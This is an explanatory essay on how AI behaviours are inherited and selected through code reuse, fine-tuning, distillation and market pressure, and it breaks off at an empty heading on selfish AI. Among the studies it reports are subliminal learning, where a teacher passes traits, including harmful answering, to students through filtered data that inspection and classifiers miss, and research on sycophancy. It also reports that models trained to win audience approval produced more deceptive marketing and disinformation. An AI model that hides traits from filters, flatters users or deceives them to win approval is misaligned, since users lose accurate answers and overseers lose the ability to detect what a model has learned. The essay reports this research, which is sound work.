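# How machine behaviours spread and evolve through copying, open source and market selection

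## The evolution question in the study of machine behaviour

Machine behaviour is the empirical study of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do in the settings where people use them. The term also refers to the observable behaviour itself. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed it as a scientific field in *Machine behaviour* (*Nature*, 2019), modelling it on ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. They also proposed that machine behaviours evolve, in that developers copy them from one system to the next, and some spread while others die out.

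According to Quanta Magazine's *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Rahwan, then at the MIT Media Lab, had wondered why only computer scientists were studying AI algorithms. Two years later he had gathered 22 colleagues from fields including robotics, economics, anthropology and evolutionary biology. They complained that the people who study an AI system are usually those who built it, and that builders mostly check whether it does its job, such as classifying documents accurately. The group also wanted to know how an algorithm acts in unfamiliar surroundings and how it affects the people around it. Reading the code often won't answer these questions, because companies keep much of it secret, and even open code can be a poor guide to what a system will do once it has learned from data and interacted with other systems.

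The authors qualify the biological framing by cautioning that studying the behaviour of algorithms does not imply that algorithms have independent agency or bear moral responsibility. If a dog bites a passer-by, the owner is responsible, but it is still useful to know how dogs behave.

### Four questions about a lane change

The framework comes from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who distinguished four questions about an animal's behaviour. Mechanism is what triggers and produces the behaviour. Development is how the individual acquired it, for instance by imitation. Function is what it contributes to survival and reproduction, and evolution is how the species came to have it. Mechanism and development explain how an animal does something, while function and evolution explain why. The answers complement each other, so a full account of a bird's song must cover both what the bird learned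 and what its ancestry enabled it to learn.

Rahwan and colleagues judged that computer scientists had made substantial progress on mechanism and development in machines but had paid less attention to function and evolution. They discuss driverless cars under all four headings and mention lane switching only under mechanism, but a single habit can be followed through all four. Suppose one make of car waits for an unusually long gap before it changes lanes.

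The mechanism includes the car's driving policy, the program that turns sensor readings into steering and braking, which sets a minimum gap. It also includes the hardware, since the gap the car needs in practice depends on how accurately it detects other vehicles and how quickly its steering responds. Development is how this particular car acquired the behaviour. Engineers may have written the minimum in by hand, the policy may have formed in training on recordings of careful drivers, or an update after the sale may have lengthened the gap.

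Function concerns what the long gap does now for the people whose choices decide the car's future. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that, without outside regulation, cars may sell less well if they do not put their own passengers' safety first. If a long gap reassures buyers, it helps sell the car and gives rival firms a reason to copy it.

Suppose the maker took its path-planning code from a shared library, and its developers had chosen the gap for an older car with short-range sensors. The new car's sensors reach much farther, but the long gap remains because nobody rewrote that part of the code. This evolutionary explanation accounts for a gap that the present car and its market do not explain.

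The two explanations also lead to different expectations about other cars. If buyers' preferences explain the long gap, makers who wrote their software independently should arrive at long gaps too. If ancestry explains it, long gaps should turn up in cars that use the shared library and be no more common than chance elsewhere, whatever buyers like. Telling the two apart therefore requires comparing many cars and having some record of where each maker got its code.

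### Present success and past reuse

Rahwan and colleagues illustrate the difference between function and evolution with the human hand, which evolved from the fin of a bony fish. Only that history explains how the bones are arranged, even though people do not use their hands mainly for swimming.

For machines, function means usefulness to some human stakeholder. A behaviour that serves the company, hospital or city government running a system gives others a reason to copy it. The authors' most obvious case is automated trading, where developers take successful strategies from one firm to another, or rivals observe and reverse-engineer them. A behaviour can succeed in this way without benefiting anyone else. A social media site that maximises engagement may feed polarisation or false news, but a site that doesn't maximise engagement may lose out to one that does.

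A behaviour's current function later becomes part of its evolutionary history. The reason for copying a behaviour today will help explain why it is present some versions later, when that reason may no longer apply. A behaviour's prevalence is therefore weak evidence that it is useful now.

Biological terms can be applied to machines as follows. A trait is any property on which one can compare systems. A behavioural trait is something a system does, such as waiting for a long gap in traffic. A recorded trait is something stated in its documentation, such as the terms of its licence. Variation means that systems differ in a trait. Inheritance means that a later system has a trait because somebody copied something from an earlier one. Selection means that a trait becomes more common because people keep, buy or copy systems with it more often than systems without it. Drift is a chance change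 in how common a trait is. For example, if two firms whose cars accept short gaps go bankrupt over a property deal, accepting short gaps becomes rarer even though nobody objected to it. Rahwan and colleagues list drift among the forces that shape animal behaviour, but give no example of it in machines.

Three of the 2019 paper's authors later applied similar terms to human culture. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that intelligent machines alter all three processes by which culture evolves: variation, transmission (the passing on of information through social learning) and selection. One of its examples is the board game Go. The quality of professional players' decisions improved very little between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. The paper also describes selection in the other direction, in which people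 choose among machines based on factors such as cost, usefulness and regulatory compliance.

The evolution question concerns what happens to behaviours once systems are in the world, whatever method produced them. Neuroevolution, despite its similar name, is a separate subject, an engineering method in which a computer program varies and selects neural networks until it finds a good one. *Evolving the Behavior of Machines* (Mouret, 2020) reviews this method.

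### The claims of 2019

The 2019 article has two paragraphs on the evolution of machines. They contain conjectures with examples, and the authors measured none of what they describe. The text is a research agenda, and most of its claims are hedged with "may" or "can".

Its central claim is that reuse creates path dependence, meaning that earlier choices constrain later ones. When developers reuse part of an algorithm in a new setting, they inherit its limitations as well as its abilities. Early decisions about microprocessor design still influence computing, and traditions such as neural networks build in assumptions that make some new algorithms easier to reach than others. An algorithm may therefore use certain features of its data and ignore others because those features mattered in an early successful application. The claim is plausible but hard to test, since a developer starting afresh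 might have picked the same features.

A second conjecture is that some behaviours spread because their underlying design is "evolvable", that is, easy to modify and robust when something around it changes. A mediocre lane-changing routine in clean, well-separated code could end up in more cars than a better routine that breaks whenever someone modifies it. A routine's popularity therefore does not necessarily show that drivers prefer it.

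Rahwan and colleagues also expect institutions to change how fast copying happens. Open-source sharing speeds it up. For example, makers of driverless cars might share libraries for object detection or path planning, along with the training data, and safety improvements would then spread through the industry. Rahwan and colleagues mention only this benefit, but a defect in a shared library would spread the same way.

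Their most striking example is the software update, which can spread a useful change in one driverless car's behaviour to millions of others at once. Animals have no close equivalent, because a mutation spreads through offspring and does not change the living population. The example also raises the question of what counts as an individual. The update changes a whole population if each car counts as an individual, but only one individual if the program does. Any statement about how common a behaviour is depends on this choice, and so does the study of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

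Law, by contrast, can limit the spread of machine behaviours, and the article names two ways it does so. A software patent can restrict inheritance by stopping a rival from copying a particular behavioural trait. A privacy law can prevent a machine from accessing, keeping or using certain information. A firm may then copy the code freely and still not get the behaviour, because the behaviour requires the restricted data.

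### Building one model from another

The article's examples of reuse are mostly code libraries, network designs and datasets, but developers now also reuse whole trained models. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they largely determine the model's output for a given input. A base model is one that a developer has trained on broad data and that others train further to make new models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the related term "foundation model" in its glossary for a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks.

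Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, as when a hospital adapts a general language model to clinical notes. The new model starts from the old one's weights, so it keeps any behaviours that the extra training does not change. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and fine-tune it. "Open source" is a stricter label that also depends on factors such as the code, the training data and the terms of use, so not every open-weight model qualifies.

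Distillation is a less direct route, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's behaviour even if its developer never sees the teacher's weights or code. A lineage is the chain or tree of models that descend from one base model. Researchers have since used lineages to study inheritance with data that the 2019 paper did not have.

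*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) maps the biological terms onto these practices. Inheritance corresponds to fine-tuning from a parent model, reusing data and keeping an architecture. Variation comes from new mixtures of data and new training objectives. Selection works through benchmark scores, which influence funding and use, so high-scoring models gain more descendants. The paper uses this mapping to interpret a simulation of abstract "beliefs", and the mapping is not evidence that real models multiply in proportion to their scores.

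### Differences from biology

Rahwan and colleagues concede that machine behaviour evolves quite differently from animal behaviour, because algorithms have a designer with an objective. When an animal's trait closely fits its environment, biologists often infer that past selection probably explains the fit. That inference is weaker for machines, because an engineer may have got the trait right at the first attempt. To show that selection was at work, a researcher has to show that systems with the trait left more copies because they had it.

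The other concession is about inheritance. Most animals have "two parents, one transmission event", while algorithms are "much more flexible". The authors do not explain this flexibility, but the contrast and their examples imply that a system can inherit from many sources and at any time. It might get its code from one source, its training data from another, and an update from a third source years after its release. Its ancestry then forms a network rather than a tree, and it is harder to tell which ancestor a trait came from. Population genetics can accommodate this. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) adapts the Wright–Fisher model, a standard description of drift in which each generation is a random sample from the one before, to allow an AI model any number of parents.

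A more basic objection is that AI lacks heritable variation, which evolution requires. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that modern AI systems do not naturally have it. A single large model does not generate variants of itself, and even a population of models tends to converge if all of them minimise the same measure of error on the same data. This is a fair point about models in isolation, but it is weaker when developers are taken into account. People who fine-tune one base model for different purposes supply variation, though how much they supply is an empirical question.

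What a designer and heritable learning do to the speed of evolution is the subject of a mathematical model by Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In each generation, every member of a lineage takes action *a* with probability *f* or action *b* with probability 1 − *f*. The environment rewards *a* with probability *p* and *b* otherwise, and whoever chose wrongly leaves no offspring. A lineage that always chooses *a* dies out the first time *b* is the right choice. Long-run growth is fastest when *f* equals *p*, and any other behaviour costs the lineage, in expected logarithmic growth per generation,

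*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

With *p* at 0.7 and *f* at 0.5, for example, the loss is about 0.08, or roughly 8 per cent less growth in a typical generation.

Lo and Zhao then compare three ways of closing the gap after the environment changes. Under Darwinian evolution, each lineage's *f* is fixed, and the population adapts only as better-suited lineages outgrow the rest, which can take arbitrarily long if they start rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals improve *f* by learning and pass the improvement on to their offspring. Fine-tuning resembles this case because the new model starts with what its parent had learned. Under agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest in the long run and Darwinian evolution slowest.

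These theorems describe an idealised population, but they give the designer's objective a definite role. If the agents test their variants against the wrong target, generating more variants only brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured scores keep improving. Natural selection, which acts on actual results, can correct the population's behaviour, though this may be slow.

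## How behaviours are inherited through code, models and data

A shared trait does not by itself prove inheritance. Designers who never copied from each other may arrive at the same behaviour because it suits similar work, as with the cars that wait for a long gap before changing lanes. Biologists face the same problem with bats and birds, which evolved wings separately because wings are useful for flying.

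Two kinds of evidence help to distinguish copying from other explanations for a shared trait. The first is an arbitrary trait, one that makes no difference to how well a system works. Neither similar tasks nor good design can explain why so many systems have it. The second is an experiment in which researchers change the supposed source, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the trait changes too. The best evidence about code is of the first kind, and the best evidence about models and data is of the second.

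### Code: the spread of the number 42

Programs that train machine-learning models use random numbers, for instance to shuffle or split data. A programmer who wants the same result twice gives the random number generator a fixed starting value, called a seed. Almost any whole number will do. Many programmers use 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to solve the same data problem. The submissions date from 2019 to mid-2026, and about 41 per cent of them set a seed. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, roughly 42 per cent of the seeded submissions used 42, and the share was rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month. It then rose by about 1.2 points a month, and reached 91.9 per cent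 in May 2026. (Burtch's text gives the later rate as 0.92 points, but in the regression table that figure is the increase in the slope, which comes on top of the original 0.3.)

If programmers picked their seeds independently, the values would vary widely. The tasks can't explain the agreement either, because the contests posed many different problems, and a seed that helps a model train well on one dataset has no reason to help on the next. The remaining explanation is that programmers copied their seeds.

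It is less clear who copied from whom. Programmers were already copying 42 from each other before AI assistants existed, and the assistants learned from their code. Burtch excluded near-duplicates and submissions made with Kaggle's copying function, so wholesale copying between contestants does not explain the rise. Burtch also trained a classifier to recognise comments written by AI. Among the same contestant's submissions to the same contest, those at the top of the classifier's scale were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 than those at the bottom. This is only a correlation, and it is modest compared with the total rise of about 50 points, although comments are a crude sign of how much AI help a contestant had.

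Burtch also compared submissions to the same contest by their literal text and by their approach, using a code-search model that places programs close together when they do similar things under different names. After ChatGPT's release, the text of submissions became more alike, but the similarity of their approaches did not change significantly. The text converged most in variable names, data loading and plotting, and did not converge in calls to machine-learning algorithms. Burtch attributes this to contestants telling an assistant which algorithm to use and leaving the rest to it, so that the rest converges on the assistant's defaults.

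That explanation fits the pattern, but the result for approaches may not hold outside Kaggle, which rewards contestants for doing something their rivals have not thought of. A programmer who just wants a bug fixed may let the AI choose the approach as well, and so inherit it along with the code. Even on Kaggle, contests with more AI-written comments had somewhat more similar approaches, though the association was about half as strong as the one for literal text.

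### Models: what survives further training

It is uncertain which of a parent model's behaviours survive fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by fine-tuning two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of instructions and on the other's. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds. They scored every model on 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it.

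Models had more similar bias scores when they shared a base model than when they shared instructions, which suggests that the instructions were not the main source of the biases. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are tight and well separated. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, which is still loose, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instructions and 0.014 for random grouping. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

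Some of these biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, were barely visible in the base models. On one measure of this bias, OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning and −0.32 afterwards, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instructions, most OLMo-based models still scored negative and most T5-based models positive. The fine-tuned models had apparently inherited a disposition that became clear only after further training.

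A larger study seems to support the opposite conclusion. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 lineages through 741 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Sycophancy here means changing an answer to suit the user when the user has offered no new evidence. The researchers wrote a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user disagree. They measured how much more often the model changed its verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

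Huang and Cai measured separately how much a model gives way under pressure on average and which questions it gives way on. In most lineages the average was already substantial before any fine-tuning, and later training moved it up or down, typically by about 0.11 on a probability scale. They also tried to predict each released model's pattern across questions from earlier or related models, after allowing for how those models answered without pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, they could remove 85 per cent of the remaining error by using a checkpoint from late in its own training, after developers had trained it on people's or models' preferences between answers. A sibling model that other developers had made from the same base removed 19 per cent. In the main comparison of moral verdicts, which covered six released models, the base never removed more than 15 per cent.

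One question concerned someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user disagreed, the probability that Hermes-3 would change its verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's Instruct model, made from the same Llama base, it rose only from 0.49 to 0.60. Tests of one model may therefore be a poor guide to another, even when both share a base. When researchers looked for the fifth of questions on which Tülu-3 70B gave way most, testing its preceding checkpoint identified 90 per cent of them, while testing a sibling model identified 50 per cent.

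In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied a simpler behaviour, the choice of metaphor. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated topics to teach it the format. They then asked it for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For most of these topics, one metaphor, such as a river for time, was clearly the most common in the model's answers, though it appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning data.

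Fortier and colleagues next added a single example per topic to the training set. When the example used the metaphor the model already used most, that metaphor made up 48 to 92 per cent of later answers. When it used the sixth most common metaphor, the figure was only 1 to 12 per cent, and the model did not learn implausible metaphors, such as time as a sandwich. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but cannot introduce one. That conclusion is too strong, because in their own follow-up five to seven copies of the implausible example were enough to implant it for time, the only topic they tested in this way. Seven examples are less than 1 per cent of the training set, and commercial fine-tuning uses far more data.

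These results conflict less than they appear to. Itzhak and colleagues mostly measured general tendencies, and Huang and Cai agree that a general tendency to give way is usually present early. But this doesn't fully explain the difference, because Itzhak and colleagues also compared models scenario by scenario, and grouping them by base model still worked better, although its lead was smaller (0.066 against 0.034).

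The amount of further training probably also matters. Itzhak and colleagues gave their own models one round of instruction training, with a method that limits how the weights can change. Most of the released models in Huang and Cai's study had gone through several full stages of training. Where developers had skipped the instruction stage and used only reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, the base model predicted the pattern much better, removing 33 to 94 per cent of the remaining error. Huang and Cai's method also excludes whatever can be predicted from a model's answers without pressure, which may include some of what the model inherits from its base.

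Most plausibly, a base model supplies many dispositions of different strengths, and further training determines which appear. Fortier and colleagues found that the most common metaphor sometimes differed between the Llama base model, their own fine-tuned version and Meta's. To settle this, researchers would have to swap complete training programmes between base models and compare the results, both on average and question by question.

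### Data: subliminal learning

Distillation usually passes on a behaviour in a straightforward way. If the teacher writes rude replies, a student trained on them will be rude, and a developer can prevent this by removing the rude replies. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that such filtering can fail, and published the full study in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

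In their main experiment, the researchers make a teacher by instructing a copy of an ordinary language model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that does not fit a strict format, so that only numbers remain. They then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the original model without the instruction about owls, on these numbers and ask it for its favourite animal. The student names owls substantially more often than it did before fine-tuning. To check whether training on numbers has this effect by itself, they also train a control student on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

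The effect also occurred with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. A teacher that gave harmful answers also passed on this tendency, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither manual inspection nor AI classifiers reliably found the trait in the data.

The trait usually passed only between models with the same base. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, and Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint. This pattern suggests that the numbers didn't carry an ordinary meaning connected with owls, because any capable model should have been able to pick that up.

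Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a common starting point helps. The idea is easiest to see when the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let the student start with weights *θ* and the teacher have weights *θ* + *d*, where *d* is small. On any given input, their outputs differ by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One small training step changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap of this change with *d* is proportional to

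*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which cannot be negative. Whenever the outputs differ at all, the step moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the input was. Since the same weights produce both the numbers and the answers about animals, a student that learns to match the numbers may also change its answers about animals. If the student starts from different weights, the gap in outputs no longer reflects *d* alone and the argument fails.

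The theorem does not directly cover a teacher that has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instructions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this case. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, which affects the numbers it writes as well as its answers about animals. A student that learns to reproduce the numbers acquires nearly the same shift. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. The same concept corresponds to a different direction in a different model, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between different base models.

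The account also predicts which traits will pass from teacher to student. Adding the relevant shift directly to Qwen2.5-7B did not make it favour giraffes, and a preference for giraffes did not pass to its students either. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning on the same model in eight other kinds of training task, though unevenly. When the task was to summarise text, a preference for whales passed almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

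A student model may also pick up the topic of its teacher's preference but little of the attitude. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication in which the original model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8 per cent of its answers. The figure was 42 per cent for students trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to love cats, and 39 per cent when the teacher was instructed to hate them. The teacher's attitude made a large difference for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers when the teacher loved it and 3 per cent when the teacher hated it.

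### Is subliminal learning an artefact?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an efficient method of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's size depends on a number called its rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect rises and then falls as the rank increases, and that it vanishes under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

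The researchers also found that subliminal learning depends heavily on the prompt. In one test, they fine-tuned a Qwen model, the student, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's standard opening instructions. When the student received the same instructions at test time, it named a wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers. Without instructions, it did so in 12.9 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. Switching off the fine-tuning add-on only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

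The rise and fall of subliminal learning with rank seems solid. The AI agents described in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) also found it. But when they trained only the earlier layers of the network, the effect returned at a rank where it had failed, so a large rank does not in itself prevent it. Blank and colleagues, like Nief and colleagues, saw no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning.

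In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found subliminal learning in Pythia-160M, a very small model. They also found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, which contradicts the view that a shared base is necessary, but this transfer was much weaker. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after training long enough to damage the student's general command of language.

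In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word instead of on finished text. A shared base model mattered less here and gave no consistent advantage. The signal was also less hidden, because the list includes a probability for the word "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. Transfer fell sharply when the researchers left animal names out of the calculation.

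Calling subliminal learning an "artefact" therefore goes too far, but Nief and colleagues are right that the strength of the effect depends on details a developer might change without thinking about it. This makes it hard to say how often subliminal learning happens outside the laboratory. LoRA is widely used, so the effect would still matter even if it occurred only with LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found the most consistent effects in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, and OpenAI does not disclose the method that service uses.

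### Reconstructing lineages

If a trait can pass through data that look harmless, testing a model's behaviour may not be enough, and an evaluator may need to know where the model and its training data came from. Often nobody has written this down. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, lacked information about their heritage. Developers name parent models voluntarily, and nobody checks the entries. These gaps limit any count of a model's descendants, even in a census of 1.86 million models.

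Horwitz and colleagues showed that the weights themselves preserve much of the missing record. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so a parent and child have more similar weights than distant relatives do. In a test tree of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with the number of steps between them. Distance cannot show which of two models came first. For that, the researchers used kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

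*k* = E[(*w* − *μ*)⁴] / (E[(*w* − *μ*)²])²,

where *w* is a weight in one layer and *μ* is the layer's average. Summed over layers, this figure tends to rise while a base model is learning from broad data and fall during fine-tuning, so the parent is normally the model with the higher value. An algorithm then finds the family tree that best fits both the distances and the directions.

Companies often keep a model's weights private, so its ancestry cannot always be traced from them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the probabilities a model assigns to given texts. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the examples it learned from, and its descendants inherit some of that increase. On 25 small trees, the method identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time, compared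 with about 17 per cent for guessing in a tree of seven models. The test conditions were favourable because the researchers knew which model was the root and which tasks the fine-tuning had covered, had the training examples, and had every model in the tree.

Both methods assume that each model has one parent, which rules out models that developers make by merging several others. They also trace descent only through fine-tuning. If a student model has a different architecture from its teacher, it belongs to a different tree by definition, however much of its behaviour it learned from the teacher's output. Neither method will show the connection unless the developer has kept a record of the training data.

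## How markets, users and law select behaviours

A trait can become more common without selection, even if nobody prefers the systems that have it. Developers may deliberately build the trait into each new system. It may also become more common by chance, through drift, especially when most copies come from a few firms or base models. Or a shared tool may put the same default into everything people make with it, which is probably how AI coding assistants helped to spread the random seed 42.

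Suppose five base models have a permissive licence, which allows almost any reuse, and five have a restrictive one. If each model has ten children, and one in five children of the restrictive models switches to a permissive licence, the permissive share rises without selection from 50 per cent among the base models to 60 per cent among their children. Selection produces the same rise if no child switches but each permissive model has 15 children instead of ten.

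An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 separates these effects:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is 1 for a model that has the trait and 0 otherwise, *w* is its number of children, Δ*z* is the average *z* of its children minus its own, and a bar marks an average over all models. The covariance term is positive when models with the trait have more children. This can happen by luck, so a researcher must rule out such drift, for example by checking whether the same advantage recurs in many lineages. The other term covers changes between parent and child, whether from design or from a tool's defaults.

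### Changes between parent and child models

The largest body of evidence concerns changes between parent and child models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and built family trees from the parents that developers had named. They treated each model's metadata (short tags for things like licence, language and task) as its DNA. They counted two models as similar if their metadata shared many terms, and gave rare terms more weight.

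Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, but fine-tuned siblings were more like each other than like their parent. Random copying errors would make a child more like its parent than its siblings, because two siblings differ by both their sets of errors, while a child differs from its parent only by its own. Laufer and colleagues conclude that children tend to depart from their parents in similar ways. They call these one-way changes "drift", but in biology that word means change by chance, so "directed change" is clearer.

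Shared tools may partly explain why siblings resemble each other. About 30 per cent of derived models have documentation labelled as automatically generated, and the researchers think fine-tuning software writes this text. Two developers who fine-tune the same base model with the same software will publish similar records without choosing to. Siblings also share a tag that names their parent, and the parent does not have this tag.

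The licences show a strong direction. In 14.98 per cent of 320,065 parent–child pairs, the child had a different licence from its parent. The researchers arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, and 84 per cent of the changes ran the same way along it. They went mostly from restrictive licences, such as those Google and Meta wrote for their Gemma and Llama models, towards permissive and "copyleft" ones. (Copyleft licences allow reuse if derived works keep the same terms.)

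Some of these changes appear to break the parent's licence. The Gemma licence requires developers to give its terms to anyone who receives a derived model, and those terms include a ban on sexually explicit uses. Children of Gemma-licensed models that have a different licence most often use Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such conditions.

Large base models tend to list many supported languages, while their descendants list one or a few, usually including English. A parent model's documentation is also about twice as long as its child's, on average.

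Laufer and colleagues suggest that market and social pressure towards openness outweighs the threat of legal enforcement. The licence data are consistent with this but do not test it, because they only count licence changes between parent and child models. If relicensed models attracted more users or descendants than models that kept their parent's licence, that would be evidence of market selection. The effect of enforcement could be studied by comparing how often developers relicense before and after a licence owner sues someone.

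There are also simpler explanations. A developer may never have read the parent model's licence, or may have left a permissive default in a template. In neither case did the developer weigh openness against legal risk. Developers who feared a lawsuit would presumably read the licence, so Laufer and colleagues may well be right that the law has little effect here, but that does not show that market pressure leads developers to choose permissive licences.

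These are all recorded traits, which may change while the behaviour stays the same. Relabelling a model does not alter its weights, and a developer usually cannot grant rights that the original owner withheld. A model whose page lists only English may still answer in French if the person who fine-tuned it didn't test any other language.

Law would affect behaviour more directly by changing what developers train base models to do. If a government required base models to refuse certain political questions, models built on them elsewhere might refuse too. To show this, researchers would have to compare base models from before and after the rule, then test models derived from them, including some fine-tuned for unrelated purposes. The refusals might not survive, since further training can change much of how a base model answers.

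### Competing for a simulated audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) measured the behaviour of two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign speeches for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Their prompts required them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. The model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose between them.

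The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. They then had the trained and untrained models compete on new material and used GPT-4o to check the results for harmful content.

El and Zou report that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5 per cent more engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

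The sales and election figures combine results from different models or training methods. For instance, the 6.3 per cent gain in sales came from Llama without text feedback, where deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 per cent. The gains are measured in percentage points above an even split of the audience's choices. The table gives matched results, all with text feedback.

| Task and model | Choices won against the untrained model | Share of messages flagged, before and after training |
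|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.08% to 6.41%; populism: 23.02% to 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.66% to 4.79%; unsafe encouragement: 1.60% to 1.86% |

The sales result is weak. The increase was about three misleading pitches in 1,024, which is smaller than the variation between three runs of the check on the untrained model (1.76 to 2.54 per cent). The rise in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much less likely to be noise. But the check counted any number that was not in the source as disinformation, and in one example the model gave a death toll of 80 where the article said at least 78.

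Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models and both training methods. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and contained less disinformation. The pattern was less consistent when El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by personality. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18.0 and 19.3 per cent on average, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

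Experiments with simulated audiences cannot show what happens after the audience makes its choice. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A real buyer who received a case made of something else could return it, leave a bad review, avoid the seller in future or complain to a regulator. The simulated buyers could do none of this. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to punish fabrication.

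Real people also chose between product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama models, and they picked the trained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent). This suggests that the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to the simulation. It does not show that people reward deception, because GPT-4o had flagged only about one in 40 of the trained model's pitches. A more direct test would check whether buyers choose a misleading pitch more often than an accurate one for the same product.

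In this experiment the audience selected messages, and the researchers turned those choices into training data. A company doing the same could discard false messages first, and its suppliers can also intervene. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial service, safety checks blocked the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks, so OpenAI's policy eliminated one variant before any voter could choose it.

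### The argument that competition favours selfish AI

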